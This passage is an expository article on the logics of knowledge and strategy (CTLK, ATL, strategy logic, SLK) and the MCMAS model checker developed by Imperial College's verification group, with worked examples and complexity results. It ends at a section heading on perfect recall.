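# Logics of Knowledge and Strategy in Imperial College's Verification of Autonomous Systems Group

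## How the group models agents and what they know

The Verification of Autonomous Systems (VAS) group at Imperial College London, led by Alessio Lomuscio, develops mathematical methods for proving how systems of autonomous agents behave. Lomuscio completed his doctorate in formal epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, in 1999, according to his *Towards Verifiable AI*. He joined Imperial in 2006 after posts at King's College London and University College London. The group was still called VAS in March 2023. By February 2025, when Imperial advertised a talk by him, Lomuscio was leading the "Safe AI Lab", and the group is now called the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL). SAIL's *Publications* lists 184 papers from 2006 to 2026, and the recent ones are mostly about neural networks. Lomuscio's main co-authors on the logic have been Franco Raimondi, who built the group's verification tool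 MCMAS with him; Wojciech Penczek, of the Polish Academy of Sciences; Francesco Belardinelli, whom FMAI Lab's *Current members* lists as head of a separate Imperial lab; and Aniello Murano and Sasha Rubin.

A multi-agent system consists of several agents and an environment, which change state together through their joint actions. Examples include robots moving around a warehouse, or the parties to a security protocol together with the network that carries their messages. The group's basic problem is model checking, which means deciding by algorithm whether a model of such a system satisfies a formula in some logic. Engineers have long done this for formulas about time, such as "the program never deadlocks". Lomuscio and his co-authors also wanted to check that an eavesdropper never learns a key, which required a definition of knowledge that a computer can evaluate.

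### Interpreted systems

They took it from Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, whose book *Reasoning about Knowledge* (1995) sets out a kind of model with the name interpreted system. In the version that SAIL gives in the MCMAS manual, it has these parts:

- Each agent i has a finite set Lᵢ of local states. A local state is what the agent has access to at a moment.
- Each agent has a finite set Actᵢ of actions.
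- A protocol Pᵢ lists, for every local state, the actions the agent may take there. Where it lists several, the agent picks one and the model leaves open which.
- An evolution function tᵢ takes the agent's current local state and everybody's actions, and returns the agent's next local state.
- The environment is one more agent, with states, actions, a protocol and an evolution function of its own. Part of its local state may be visible to the others.
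- A set I contains the initial global states, and a valuation V fixes which basic facts are true in which global states.

A global state combines the local states of all the agents and the environment. All agents act at the same time, and their joint action takes the system from one global state to the next. The reachable states are those the system can get to from I when every agent follows its protocol, and only these count in what follows.

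Fagin and his co-authors allowed infinitely many local states and defined a single evolution function for the whole system. The manual requires finite sets because the algorithms do. It also defines a separate evolution function for each agent, which is equivalent and shorter to write down.

Older epistemic logic starts from a set of "possible worlds" and a relation linking the worlds an agent cannot tell apart, without specifying where that relation comes from. In an interpreted system, the relation comes from the agent's local states, so an agent cannot tell two global states apart if its local state is the same in both. Raimondi, in *Using multi-agent systems to go beyond temporal patterns verification*, considers this the key point because it ties knowledge to the actual runs of a system. This approach is called "computationally grounded", a term from Michael Wooldridge, whom Lomuscio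 names in *Team* as one of his postdoctoral supervisors.

### A safe with an unknown code

Suppose a single agent faces a safe whose code is either 0 or 1. The agent sees only whether the safe is closed or open. At each step it may enter 0 or 1. The right code opens a closed safe, a wrong code changes nothing, and an open safe stays open whatever the agent enters.

In the terms above, the environment's local state holds the code and the position of the door. Only the door is visible, so the agent's local state is "closed" or "open". Both closed states are initial, since the model has to cover either code. That gives four global states, all reachable:

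| Global state | Code | Agent sees | Entering 0 leads to | Entering 1 leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 0 | closed | O0 | C0 |
| C1 | 1 | closed | C1 | O1 |
| O0 | 0 | open | O0 | O0 |
| O1 | 1 | open | O1 | O1 |

The group mostly uses computation tree logic (CTL) to describe what happens over time. Each CTL operator is a pair of letters. The first is E ("on some path from here") or A ("on every path from here"), where a path is an infinite run of the system. The second is X ("in the next state"), F ("at some point"), G ("always") or U ("until"). At C0 the formula EX open is true, because entering 0 opens the safe. AF open ("on every path the safe opens at some point") is false there, because the protocol allows an agent to enter 1 forever and never get in.

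Expressing knowledge requires one more operator, Kᵢ. The formula Kᵢφ means "agent i knows φ", and it is true in a global state if φ is true in every reachable state that agent i cannot distinguish from it. Because there is only one agent at the safe, the subscript can be omitted.

At C0 the agent's local state is "closed", and the reachable states with that local state are C0 and C1. EX open is true in both, by entering 0 in the one and 1 in the other. So K EX open holds: the agent knows that some next action opens the safe. But the code is 0 at C0 and 1 at C1, so K code0 fails, and so does K code1. The agent knows that the code is 0 or 1 and does not know which. (Whether an agent in this position is able to open the safe is a question about strategies, and needs more logic than this.)

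If the agent enters 0 at C0, the safe opens and the system moves to O0. The agent does not know that the code is 0, because its local state is "open" at both O0 and O1, and at O1 the code is 1. A person who had typed 0 and seen the safe open would know the code, but the agent's local state does not record which digit it entered. A designer who wants the agent to remember this must include it in the local state, for instance by splitting "open" into "opened with 0" and "opened with 1". Then K code0 is true once a 0 has opened the safe.

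The choice of initial states matters as much. If the designer had made C0 the only initial state, C1 and O1 would be unreachable, code0 would be true in every reachable state, and the agent would know the code before touching the safe, without any evidence for it. Every agent counts as knowing whatever the designer builds into every run, so a proof that an agent knows something doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has evidence for it.

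A designer sometimes wants an agent to know that one of several things is true without knowing which. Raimondi's example is David Chaum's dining cryptographers protocol. Either one of three cryptographers or the US National Security Agency has paid for the cryptographers' dinner, and the three want to find out whether it was one of them without revealing who. Each flips a coin that only they and their right-hand neighbour can see, then announces whether the two coins they can see are the same or different. A cryptographer who has paid announces the opposite of the truth. Going round the table and back to the first coin, there must be an even number of changes between heads and tails, so an odd number of "different" announcements means that one of the three paid. The formula to check is that in every reachable state after the announcements, a cryptographer who did not pay either knows that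 none of the three did, or knows that one of the other two did but does not know which.

### Knowledge in groups

"The group knows" can mean several things. The weakest is distributed knowledge, which is what the members would know if they pooled their information. A group has distributed knowledge of φ if φ is true in every reachable state that no member can distinguish from the actual one. In an example from Jamroga and Penczek's *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, two robots push a carriage that may be in position 0, 1 or 2. When it is in position 0, one robot cannot rule out position 2 and the other cannot rule out position 1. Neither robot knows where the carriage is, but together they have distributed knowledge that it is in position 0.

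A group has common knowledge of φ if everybody knows φ, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on without end. In the model, this means that φ is true in every state that can be reached from the current one in any number of steps, where each step joins two states that some member of the group cannot tell apart.

The bit transmission protocol, a stock example from Fagin and his co-authors' book that the group has also modelled in MCMAS, shows how much stronger common knowledge is than plain knowledge. A sender transmits one bit over a channel that may lose messages, and repeats it until an acknowledgement arrives. The sender then knows that the receiver knows the bit. The receiver cannot tell whether its acknowledgement got through, so it does not know that the sender knows this. Further acknowledgements can add more levels of knowledge about knowledge, but common knowledge requires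 every level, so it never arises over a faulty channel.

### Labelling states with a formula

CTLK, which adds knowledge operators to CTL, can express the claim about the closed safe, K EX open ∧ ¬K code0. A model checker evaluates a CTLK formula by computing the set of reachable states in which each subformula is true, starting with the smallest subformulas.

The checker reads from the valuation that open is true in {O0, O1} and code0 in {C0, O0}. For EX open, it collects every state with at least one successor in {O0, O1}, which is all four, since an open safe stays open.

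According to SAIL's manual, the checker finds where Kᵢφ is true by first computing the set X of states where φ is false, then the set Y of states that agent i cannot distinguish from some member of X. In Y, the agent cannot rule out that φ is false. The checker labels all the other reachable states with Kᵢφ. For K EX open, X is empty, so Y is empty and all four states get the label. For K code0, X is {C1, O1}. The agent cannot distinguish C0 from C1 or O0 from O1, so Y contains all four states and none gets the label. Hence ¬K code0 is true everywhere, and so is the whole formula. Finally, the checker tests whether the resulting set contains every initial state. It contains both C0 and C1, so the model satisfies the formula.

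For operators that concern more than the next step, the checker repeatedly updates a set of states until the set stops changing. For E[φ U ψ], it starts with the states where ψ is true and adds those where φ is true and some successor is already in the set. For EG φ, it starts with the states where φ is true and removes those with no successor left in the set. For EG ¬open, it starts with {C0, C1} and removes nothing, because a wrong entry leads from each closed state back to itself, so the safe may stay shut for ever. The checker also computes common knowledge of φ by repetition. It starts with the states where φ is false, adds any state that some member of the group cannot distinguish from one already in the set, and takes the complement once the set stops growing.

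Raimondi points out that K behaves like AX ("in every next state"), except that it follows links between indistinguishable states instead of transitions. Extending an existing CTL checker to handle knowledge therefore requires few additions.

### MCMAS

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the model, so MCMAS never lists states one by one. It converts the variables to Boolean ones and handles sets of states as Boolean formulas. Users describe the agents in a language named ISPL, whose sections closely follow the definition of an interpreted system: variables for the local states, actions, protocol and evolution. Raimondi dates MCMAS to 2004, and Lomuscio and Raimondi presented it in a 2006 tool paper while both were at University College London.

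For the safe, two Boolean variables are enough: x, true if the code is 1, and y, true if the safe is open. The formula ¬y then represents the set {C0, C1}. MCMAS stores such formulas as ordered binary decision diagrams. One can think of each diagram as a decision tree that tests the variables in a fixed order, with identical branches merged and tests that don't affect the outcome removed. The diagram for ¬y tests only one variable, and would still do so in a model with forty Boolean variables, where ¬y might hold in half a trillion states. A diagram's size depends on the formula and on the order of the variables. A poor order can make a diagram larger by orders of magnitude, so MCMAS offers several initial orders and can rearrange the variables as it runs.

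The labelling algorithm works as before, but on diagrams instead of lists. For the knowledge step, MCMAS takes the diagram for X, the states where φ is false, and removes every variable that is not part of the agent's local state. The result describes all the combinations that look to the agent like some state in X. Intersecting it with the reachable states gives Y. For K code0 at the safe, X is the formula x. The agent sees only y, so x is removed, no condition remains, and Y is the set of all reachable states, as before. MCMAS therefore doesn't need to build the indistinguishability relation, which would be computationally demanding.

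If a formula Kᵢφ fails, MCMAS can produce a counterexample, which is a state that agent i cannot rule out and in which φ is false. MCMAS also checks formulas about what agents can enforce. *MCMAS* (2017), the journal paper on the tool, compares it with other model checkers for multi-agent systems. SAIL still offers the tool for download.

### Do agents really know all that?

Under this definition, an agent that knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ, because if φ and the implication are true in every state the agent cannot rule out, so is ψ. The agent also knows every logical truth, since logical truths are true in all states. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and no person or machine has it. The definition also implies that an agent that does not know something knows that it does not know it. Raimondi calls the result "a very strong notion" of knowledge.

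A second safe shows how strong this definition of knowledge is. Its door displays the product of two large primes, and its code is the smaller of them. The agent sees the product, so the product is part of its local state. The code is the same in every reachable state with that product on the door, so the agent knows the code by this definition, even if it has no practical way to factor the product.

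The usual reply is that K is knowledge an outside observer ascribes to the agent, not a description of the agent's own reasoning. Jamroga and Penczek note that such models normally take the point of view of an external, omniscient observer, typically the system's designer, who can see every global state. Kφ then means that the information in the agent's local state guarantees that φ is true. On this reading, closure under consequence is not a defect, because information that guarantees φ and guarantees that φ implies ψ also guarantees ψ.

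The reply works well for claims of ignorance. If an eavesdropper does not know a key even in this generous sense, no computation on what it has seen will make it certain of the key, though it may still guess with good odds. This is why the definition has worked well for security protocols. The reply is much weaker for claims of knowledge, because a proof that a pilot "knows" the aircraft is stalling shows that the instruments carry the information, but the pilot may still fail to put it together.

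### Quantified epistemic logics

CTLK formulas can refer only to basic facts listed in advance. If there are two possible codes, the formula for "the agent knows what the code is" is K code0 ∨ K code1. If the code can be any length, there is no such formula, because it would have to be infinitely long.

Belardinelli and Lomuscio's quantified epistemic logics add individuals, relations between them, and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is". Their models are interpreted systems with a domain of individuals. K ∃x Code(x) means that the agent knows there is a code, while ∃x K Code(x) means that there is a particular code the agent knows to be the right one. An agent in front of a closed safe normally knows that there is a code but not which one it is, so the first formula is true and the second is false.

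The group's completeness theorems concern proof, whereas the rest of this section concerned checking a single model. For several such logics, the group gave a list of axioms and rules and showed that every formula true in all models of the relevant class can be derived from them. No such list exists for full first-order logic once time is added, so the group proved completeness for fragments that allow at most one free variable inside the scope of a temporal or knowledge operator. These theorems do not provide an algorithm for deciding whether a given formula can be derived, and no such algorithm exists for first-order logic, even without knowledge or time.

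## What agents can achieve, and with which strategies

CTLK can express what may happen and what agents know, but not what an agent can bring about. When the safe is closed, EX open means only that some allowed action opens it, not that the agent is in a position to pick that action. When several agents act at once, following a path may also depend on the others' cooperation.

### The ability operator of ATL

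Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman devised alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) to express what agents can achieve. In place of E and A, it has an operator ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ for every group of agents Γ. The formula ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X φ is true in a state if the members of Γ have strategies that make φ true in the next state, whatever the other agents do. A strategy specifies an agent's action in every situation it may meet. Similarly, ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩F φ, ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩G φ and ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩[φ U ψ] are true if Γ has strategies that ensure the temporal condition holds on every path they allow. The operator is equivalent to E if Γ contains every agent and to A if Γ is empty.

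Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman assumed that every player sees the whole global state. At the safe, this assumption credits the agent with a strategy it cannot carry out. These are the rules it might follow while the safe is closed:

| Rule | Result at C0 | Result at C1 |
|---|---|---|
| Enter 0 | opens | stays closed |
| Enter 1 | stays closed | opens |
| Enter 0 at C0 and 1 at C1 | opens | opens |

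Because of the third rule, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩X open is true at both C0 and C1. These are the only states the agent considers possible, so K ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩X open is also true. According to ATL, then, the agent can open the safe at the first attempt and knows that it can. But the agent sees the same closed door in both states, so it cannot follow the third rule.

### Strategies an agent can follow

A strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same action in any two situations the agent cannot tell apart. The first two rules are uniform and the third is not. If a uniform strategy is also memoryless, meaning that it depends only on the current state, it is a function from the agent's local states to its actions. In a group, each member's strategy must be uniform for that member, so no member can act on what only another member sees.

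Uniformity alone does not settle whether the agent can open the safe, because at C0 the uniform strategy "enter 0" does open it. Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguishes two kinds of ability:

- An agent has the objective ability to achieve something if it has a uniform strategy that succeeds from the actual state.
- It has the subjective ability if it has a single uniform strategy that succeeds from every state it cannot distinguish from the actual one.

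For a group, subjective ability requires success from every state that at least one member considers possible.

When the code is 0, entering 0 opens the safe, so the agent has the objective ability to open it in one step. It lacks the subjective ability, because neither digit works for both codes. It also has the objective ability at C1, by entering the other digit, so it knows that it has a winning action but not which one. Logicians call this knowing *de dicto* that there is a winning strategy, as opposed to knowing one *de re*. K ∃x Code(x) and ∃x K Code(x) differ in the same way, with codes in place of strategies.

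Whether an agent has objective ability depends on where the model starts. In Jamroga's version of the safe, a guard sets a one-digit code during the run, a robber then gets one try, and a wrong digit sets off an alarm. Before the guard acts, there is only one state to evaluate, and under a uniform strategy the robber must enter the same digit whatever the guard does. The robber therefore lacks even objective ability. If the code were already set in the initial states, the robber would have objective ability, but would know no more when facing the vault.

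### What agents may bring about and what they can enforce

Lomuscio and Raimondi (2006), in *Model Checking Knowledge, Strategies, and Games in Multi-Agent Systems*, brought ATL into the group's framework. They defined strategies on local states from the start, but still found the operator ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ misleading because a model checker evaluates it in one global state at a time and may pick a different strategy for each. They concluded that, under this definition, ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩ describes what agents may bring about, possibly by guessing, rather than what they can enforce.

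Their remedy was to fix the strategy before looking at the state. The checker replaces the protocol of each agent in Γ with a deterministic one, which allows a single action per local state, and checks the formula in the resulting system. It tries combinations of deterministic protocols until one makes the formula true or none are left. In the safe example, the agent has four such protocols (two digits for each of two local states), and none of them makes ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩X open true at both C0 and C1. The number of protocols grows quickly, since an agent with k choices in each of n local states has kⁿ of them.

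In one test case, a player and the environment each draw a card from a deck of three, in which the ace beats the king, the king beats the queen and the queen beats the ace. The player may then keep its card or exchange it. MCMAS found in 0.15 seconds that the player has a winning strategy under the first reading, but not if it must act uniformly. In Nim, players take objects from heaps in full view of each other, so the distinction between the two readings doesn't matter. For heaps of three, four and five objects, a model of about 10¹⁵ states, MCMAS confirmed in 18 seconds that the first player can force a win.

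Either reading can be the right one to check. In Lomuscio and Raimondi's third example, Coyote blocks one of two tunnels without knowing which one RoadRunner will take. Coyote should want a strategy that works for both tunnels, but none exists. RoadRunner should worry that Coyote may block the right tunnel by luck. Similarly, the maker of a safe has to consider a burglar who guesses the combination, whereas someone programming a robot to open the safe needs the robot to have subjective ability.

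### Naming strategies

ATL does not name the strategies it quantifies over, so a formula cannot refer back to one. In Jamroga's shooting gallery example, a man with no memory knows that a rubber duck is in one of two cells, and he can shoot left, shoot right or look. No memoryless uniform strategy guarantees that he hits the duck, because a man whose rule is to look will keep looking. But ⟨⟨man⟩⟩X ⟨⟨man⟩⟩F shot is true, because after he has looked, the inner operator discards the old strategy and lets him adopt a new one, such as "always shoot left".

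Strategy logic (SL) gives strategies names. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Henzinger and Nir Piterman proposed the first version, and the group works with a later one by Fabio Mogavero, Murano and Vardi. SL adds three constructs to the temporal operators:

- ⟨⟨x⟩⟩φ: there is a strategy x such that φ.
- xφ: for every strategy x, φ.
- (a, x)φ: φ holds when agent a follows strategy x.

In SL, the double brackets contain a strategy variable instead of a group of agents. Once every agent has a strategy, only one path remains, so SL doesn't need the path quantifiers E and A. For two agents, ATL's ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X φ becomes ⟨⟨x⟩⟩y(1, x)(2, y)X φ.

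The order of the quantifiers matters. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, x⟨⟨y⟩⟩(1, x)(2, y)G(nobody has won) is true, because for any strategy of player 1 there is one for player 2 that always makes the same move. If ⟨⟨y⟩⟩ comes first, the formula is false, because no single strategy for player 2 draws against every strategy of player 1.

Čermák (2014), in *A Model Checker for Strategy Logic*, gives ⟨⟨x⟩⟩(a, x)(b, x)φ as a property that ATL cannot express. The formula means that agents a and b can achieve φ by both following the same strategy. This property would suit a fleet of identical robots that all run one program.

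A Nash equilibrium is also out of ATL's reach. It is a choice of strategies from which no agent can gain by deviating alone. Suppose that agent 1 wants γ₁ and agent 2 wants γ₂, where both goals are temporal formulas. An equilibrium exists if

⟨⟨x⟩⟩⟨⟨y⟩⟩ ( [ ⟨⟨z⟩⟩(1, z)(2, y)γ₁ → (1, x)(2, y)γ₁ ] ∧ [ ⟨⟨z⟩⟩(1, x)(2, z)γ₂ → (1, x)(2, y)γ₂ ] ).

The formula is true if there are a strategy x for agent 1 and a strategy y for agent 2 that satisfy two implications. If some strategy would let agent 1 reach its goal while agent 2 follows y, then x also works. If some strategy would let agent 2 reach its goal while agent 1 follows x, then y also works. Since each goal is either reached or missed, an agent can gain only by turning a miss into a success, and the two implications rule that out. The formula has to hold y fixed while agent 1 tries alternatives, and then hold x fixed while agent 2 does. If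 each agent shows one side of a coin, and agent 1 wants the sides to match while agent 2 wants them to differ, the formula is false, because whoever loses could have won by showing the other side.

### SLK: strategy logic with knowledge

In *MCMAS-SLK* (2014), Čermák, Lomuscio and colleagues added operators for individual, distributed and common knowledge to strategy logic. The resulting logic, SLK, uses interpreted systems as its models and restricts agents to memoryless, uniform strategies. The researchers chose memoryless strategies because model checking is undecidable when agents have both partial information and full memory.

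When several agents share a strategy, it must be uniform for each of them. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly that ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ ranges over the strategies that are uniform for every agent the formula binds to x. If agent a cannot tell state s from t, and agent b cannot tell t from u, the shared strategy must prescribe the same action in all three states. In effect, it can depend only on what is common knowledge among the agents who share it.

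Suppose two agents face the vault whose code the guard sets during the run. Only one of them can see the code, but each has a keypad, and the right digit on either keypad opens the door. If the agents can follow separate strategies, they can guarantee that the door opens, because the one that sees the code can enter it. They cannot guarantee this with a shared strategy, because the other agent can't see the code and so both must enter the same digit whichever code the guard sets.

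In the 2014 definition, knowledge operators apply only to formulas in which every agent has a strategy and every strategy variable has a quantifier. The formula ⟨⟨x⟩⟩K(agent, x)X open, which would express subjective ability at the safe, breaks this restriction because K comes between x and its quantifier. Čermák and colleagues adopted the restriction for simplicity and considered it easy to lift. An extension of SLK by He and colleagues removes it and also allows formulas that fix strategies for only some of the agents.

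Knight and Maubert (2019), in *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic*, object to building uniformity and memory into the definition of a strategy. Their logic quantifies over all strategies and has formulas for stating that a particular strategy is uniform or memoryless. A single formula can then describe agents with different abilities, which SLK does not allow.

### What MCMAS-SLK could check

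In SLK, the truth of a subformula can depend on which strategy each agent follows as well as on the state. The MCMAS-SLK tool therefore labels not single states but pairs of a state and an assignment of strategies to variables. It stores sets of these pairs as binary decision diagrams, with extra Boolean variables for the action each strategy prescribes. When the tool finds that a strategy exists, it can also produce one.

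Čermák and colleagues first checked the dining cryptographers protocol, once with the usual CTLK formula and once with a version that quantifies over all strategies of all participants. The times below are in seconds and exclude the time taken to compute the reachable states.

| Cryptographers | Reachable states | CTLK | SLK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45,056 | 0.30 | 2.11 |
| 12 | 212,992 | 0.02 | 11.78 |
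| 14 | 983,040 | 0.09 | 85.29 |
| 17 | 9.44 million | 0.13 | 768.34 |

The paths that strategies produce are among the paths covered by CTLK formulas, so the second formula follows from the first. The comparison therefore measures how much computation it takes to handle strategies, and establishes nothing new about the protocol. The computation grows steeply with the number of cryptographers because each one adds another strategy to encode.

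The second experiment applied the equilibrium formula to a cake-cutting game. Agents propose how to divide a cake, and the environment decides how to cut it and who gets which piece. The formula states that the environment has a strategy under which the agents have at least one Nash equilibrium and every equilibrium gives each agent a fair share. For two agents and a cake of size 2, the tool verified the formula and constructed the strategy. It failed for a cake of size 3, where the encoding needed 105 Boolean variables, most of them for strategies, and the intermediate diagrams grew to around a billion nodes.

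*Practical verification of multi-agent systems against Slk specifications* (Cermak, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) later presented the logic and the tool at journal length, with benchmarks on further scenarios. Čermák, who had written the tool as an MEng project under Lomuscio, found that in some scenarios SLK checking was feasible only for very small state spaces. In the thesis, Čermák also criticised a "complete lack of testing" in the code of MCMAS, the verification program it built on.

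### The one-goal fragment

*Verifying and Synthesising Multi-Agent Systems against One-Goal Strategy Logic Specifications* (Čermák, Lomuscio and Murano, 2015) restricts the formulas instead. A formula in one-goal strategy logic has a block of quantifiers, then one block that binds every agent to a strategy, then a temporal goal. The equilibrium formula above doesn't have this shape, because it binds the agents in several ways under the same quantifiers. The fragment also has no knowledge operators and assumes that agents see the whole global state. It therefore can't express the problem of the safe, because an agent that sees the whole state sees the code and can enter it.

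In exchange for its restrictions, the one-goal fragment of SL lets strategies use the entire history, and it still contains ATL*, the extension of ATL that allows arbitrary combinations of temporal operators. In the worst case, checking it is no harder than checking ATL*. The right action in this fragment depends only on the history and on the other agents' current actions, which a running system can supply, whereas in full SL it may depend on what another agent's strategy would do later or in a play that never takes place. To decide whether a formula holds, the checker builds a game between two players, one choosing actions for the "there is" variables and the other for the "for every" variables. A winning strategy in this game yields strategies for the agents.

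The researchers tested the tool by having it construct a scheduler that never leaves a process waiting forever, whatever the processes do. This took 0.12 seconds with two processes, 102 minutes with five, and almost 24 hours with six, although the six-process model had only 257 reachable states. The time grew largely because each process adds a condition to the formula. With formulas of fixed size, the tool could handle about 100,000 reachable states, roughly a tenth of what MCMAS can handle for plain ATL.

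### Do agents know the strategies in play?

When the safe is open at O0, the agent's local state does not reveal the code. But if the agent's strategy is to enter 0 whenever the door is closed, the safe would never have opened with code 1. An agent that knows its own strategy could therefore work out that the code is 0.

The group's methods give different answers here. SLK evaluates knowledge over all reachable states, whatever strategies the agents follow, so O1 remains possible and the agent does not know the code. Lomuscio and Raimondi's 2006 method restricts the agent's protocol before computing the reachable states. If the agent may only enter 0, O1 is unreachable, and at O0 the agent knows that the code is 0. Any other agent would reason from the same reduced set of states, as if the strategy were public.

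Huang and van der Meyden (2018), in *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, can express both answers in one logic. They make each agent's strategy a component of the global state, with the name σ(i) for the strategy of agent i. A formula can then treat σ(i) like a further agent whose information others may pool with their own. Kᵢ code0 asks what agent i knows from its local state alone, while D with the subscript {i, σ(i)} asks what follows from its local state together with its strategy. At O0 the first is false and the second true. They express that agent i knows agent j's strategy by

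∃x ( e_σ(j)(x) ∧ Kᵢ e_σ(j)(x) ).

Here e_σ(j)(x) means that j's current strategy is the same as in global state x. The whole formula means that there is a state x in which j has its current strategy, and i knows that j's strategy is the one in x.

In *Reasoning about agents that may know other agents' strategies* (2021), Belardinelli, Sophia Knight, Lomuscio, Bastien Maubert, Murano and Rubin let the modeller specify, for each agent, whose strategies it knows. This covers cases where everybody knows every strategy, where nobody knows anyone else's, and where only some are shared, such as when two agents have privately agreed on a plan. Which case to assume depends on the claim being proved. Knowing a strategy can only rule out possibilities, so a proof that an attacker never learns a secret is stronger if it assumes the attacker knows everyone's strategies. For a proof that a robot will learn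 something, it is more cautious to assume that the robot doesn't know the other agents' strategies.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) adds knowledge about who knows whose strategy. Its models contain a set of sequences of agents, in which *abc* means that a knows that b knows c's strategy. The paper illustrates the need for this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have to play cards in ascending order. Suppose player a sees that b, who moves next, holds a 1, and that c, who moves after b, holds a 2. Player a can get both cards played with one hint by telling c about the 2 instead of telling b about the 1. If all goes well, b infers that she must hold a 1 and plays it, and c then plays the 2.

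The inference works if b knows a's strategy, which is to give c the hint when b has a 1 and otherwise to tell b that she has none. If b doesn't know this, then for all she knows a would have given c the hint anyway, and she learns nothing about her own card. If b knows the strategy but a doesn't know that she does, b will still work out her card, but a can't rely on her doing so.

Some tasks require a strategy to be common knowledge, meaning that all the agents know it, all know that they all know it, and so on. In Sierra Miranda and Studer's consensus example, two agents have exchanged their input values, 0 and 1, over a reliable channel, and one of them chooses the smaller value without telling the other. They prove that this choice is common knowledge between the agents if and only if the choosing agent's strategy is also common knowledge.

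Under the standard definition of knowledge, an agent that does not know something knows that it does not. Uncertainty about strategies can also make this fail in their models, but it holds again once all strategies are common knowledge. Their language has "next" as its only temporal operator and does not quantify over strategies, so it can describe what agents know about a given strategy but not whether a suitable one exists. They leave the extension to strategy logic for future work.

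## How hard the checking is, and when it is impossible

The labelling algorithm for CTLK takes time polynomial in the number of global states. However, a model checker usually takes a compact description made of variables and rules, such as an ISPL file for MCMAS, rather than an explicit description that lists every state and transition. If the safe has a 20-bit code, 21 Boolean variables describe it (20 for the code and one for the door), and they stand for 2,097,152 global states. An algorithm that is fast relative to the number of states can therefore be impractically slow relative to the length of the file.

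Complexity theorists classify problems by the resources an algorithm needs in the worst case. The results below use these classes:

- P: polynomial time.
- NP: polynomial time is enough to check a proposed solution.
- Δ₂ᵖ: polynomial time, if the algorithm also gets instant answers to NP questions.
- PSPACE: polynomial memory, however long the computation takes.
- EXP: exponential time.
- NEXP: exponential time is enough to check a proposed solution, which may itself be exponentially long.
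- P^NEXP: polynomial time, with instant answers to NEXP questions.
- AEXP(poly): exponential time for an algorithm that may switch polynomially often between "there is a choice" and "for every choice".
- 2EXPTIME: doubly exponential time, where the exponent itself grows exponentially.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

### Explicit and compact descriptions

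In a second paper from 2006, Lomuscio and Raimondi proved that checking CTLK is PSPACE-complete for concurrent programs, a compact format in which several small programs run side by side. The checker can save memory because it never has to build the whole model. It can find out whether some path opens the 20-bit safe by guessing the path one state at a time, and storing the current state takes only 21 bits.

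This trick fails for ATL. Wiebe van der Hoek, Lomuscio and Wooldridge showed in 2006 that checking ATL is EXP-complete when models are written in a compact format based on the input language of Mocha, another model checker. On explicit models it takes only polynomial time. Both results assume that agents see the whole global state. To decide what a group can enforce, the checker has to consider every response to each of the group's choices, then the group's next choice after each response, and so on. It is solving a game with exponentially many positions, and following a single path doesn't determine who wins. EXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so any method will be slow on some inputs, though it may still be fast on many others, as MCMAS was on Nim.

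For memoryless uniform strategies, He and colleagues worked out in 2026 what a compact description costs. The explicit column mostly collects earlier results:

| Logic | Explicit description | Compact description |
|---|---|---|
| SLK | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |
| ATL* | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| ATL | Δ₂ᵖ | P^NEXP |
| ATL with X only, objective ability | P | PSPACE |
| ATL with X only, subjective ability | between NP and Δ₂ᵖ | P^NEXP |

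Most of the complexity results in the table follow from the nature of the strategies. A memoryless uniform strategy is a list with one action for each local state. On an explicit model this list is no longer than the input, so finding a good one is an NP problem. If an agent's local state consists of 20 Boolean variables, the list has about a million entries, and finding a good one becomes a NEXP problem. An ATL formula can contain claims about ability inside other such claims, so checking it can require solving several of these problems, some of which depend on the answers to others. In SLK, "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy" can also alternate, which leads to AEXP(poly) even for formulas without knowledge operators or "until".

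The last two rows differ because of what the agents have to know. Objective ability in one step depends only on the actions in the actual state, and any allowed choice there extends to a uniform strategy. Subjective ability also depends on the other states that members of the group consider possible, and there may be exponentially many of them.

The entries for objective ability in ATL and ATL* correct a 2015 result by Xiaowei Huang, Qingliang Chen and Kaile Su, who claimed that both problems were NEXP-complete on compact descriptions. According to He and colleagues, both halves of the proof fail. To show NEXP-hardness, Huang, Chen and Su used a formula with a single X, but checking such formulas is only PSPACE-complete. To show membership in NEXP, they gave an exponential-time procedure that switches polynomially often between "there is" and "for every", which places the problem in AEXP(poly),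 not in NEXP.

The old bound was suspicious anyway. ATL has negation, so whether a group cannot do something is as much an ATL question as whether it can. If the problem were NEXP-complete, "no" answers to NEXP questions would have checkable proofs just as "yes" answers do, and that would have been a major discovery in itself. (He and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.6-Sol to help with their own proofs.)

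### What memory adds

All the bounds in the table are for agents without memory. At the original safe with two codes, such an agent enters the same digit for as long as the door stays closed, so it may never get in. An agent with memory can enter 0 and then 1. It sees the same closed door both times, but its strategy can assign one digit to the history "closed" and another to the history "closed, closed". Remembering the latest two observations is enough.

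An agent that enters a whole 20-bit code at each step would have to remember the latest 1,048,576 observations to keep that many attempts apart. With perfect recall, strategies depend on the whole history of local states, so there is no memory limit to choose.

When a single agent with perfect recall faces an opponent, checking is still possible. John Reif proved that deciding whether such an agent can reach a goal under partial information is EXP-complete, as Berthon, Maubert and colleagues recount in *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* (2020). The checker only has to track the set of states the agent considers possible, and a finite model has finitely many such sets. In the safe example, this set starts as {C0, C1} and shrinks to {C1} if the door is still closed after the agent enters 0.

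### Why perfect recall makes ATL undecidable

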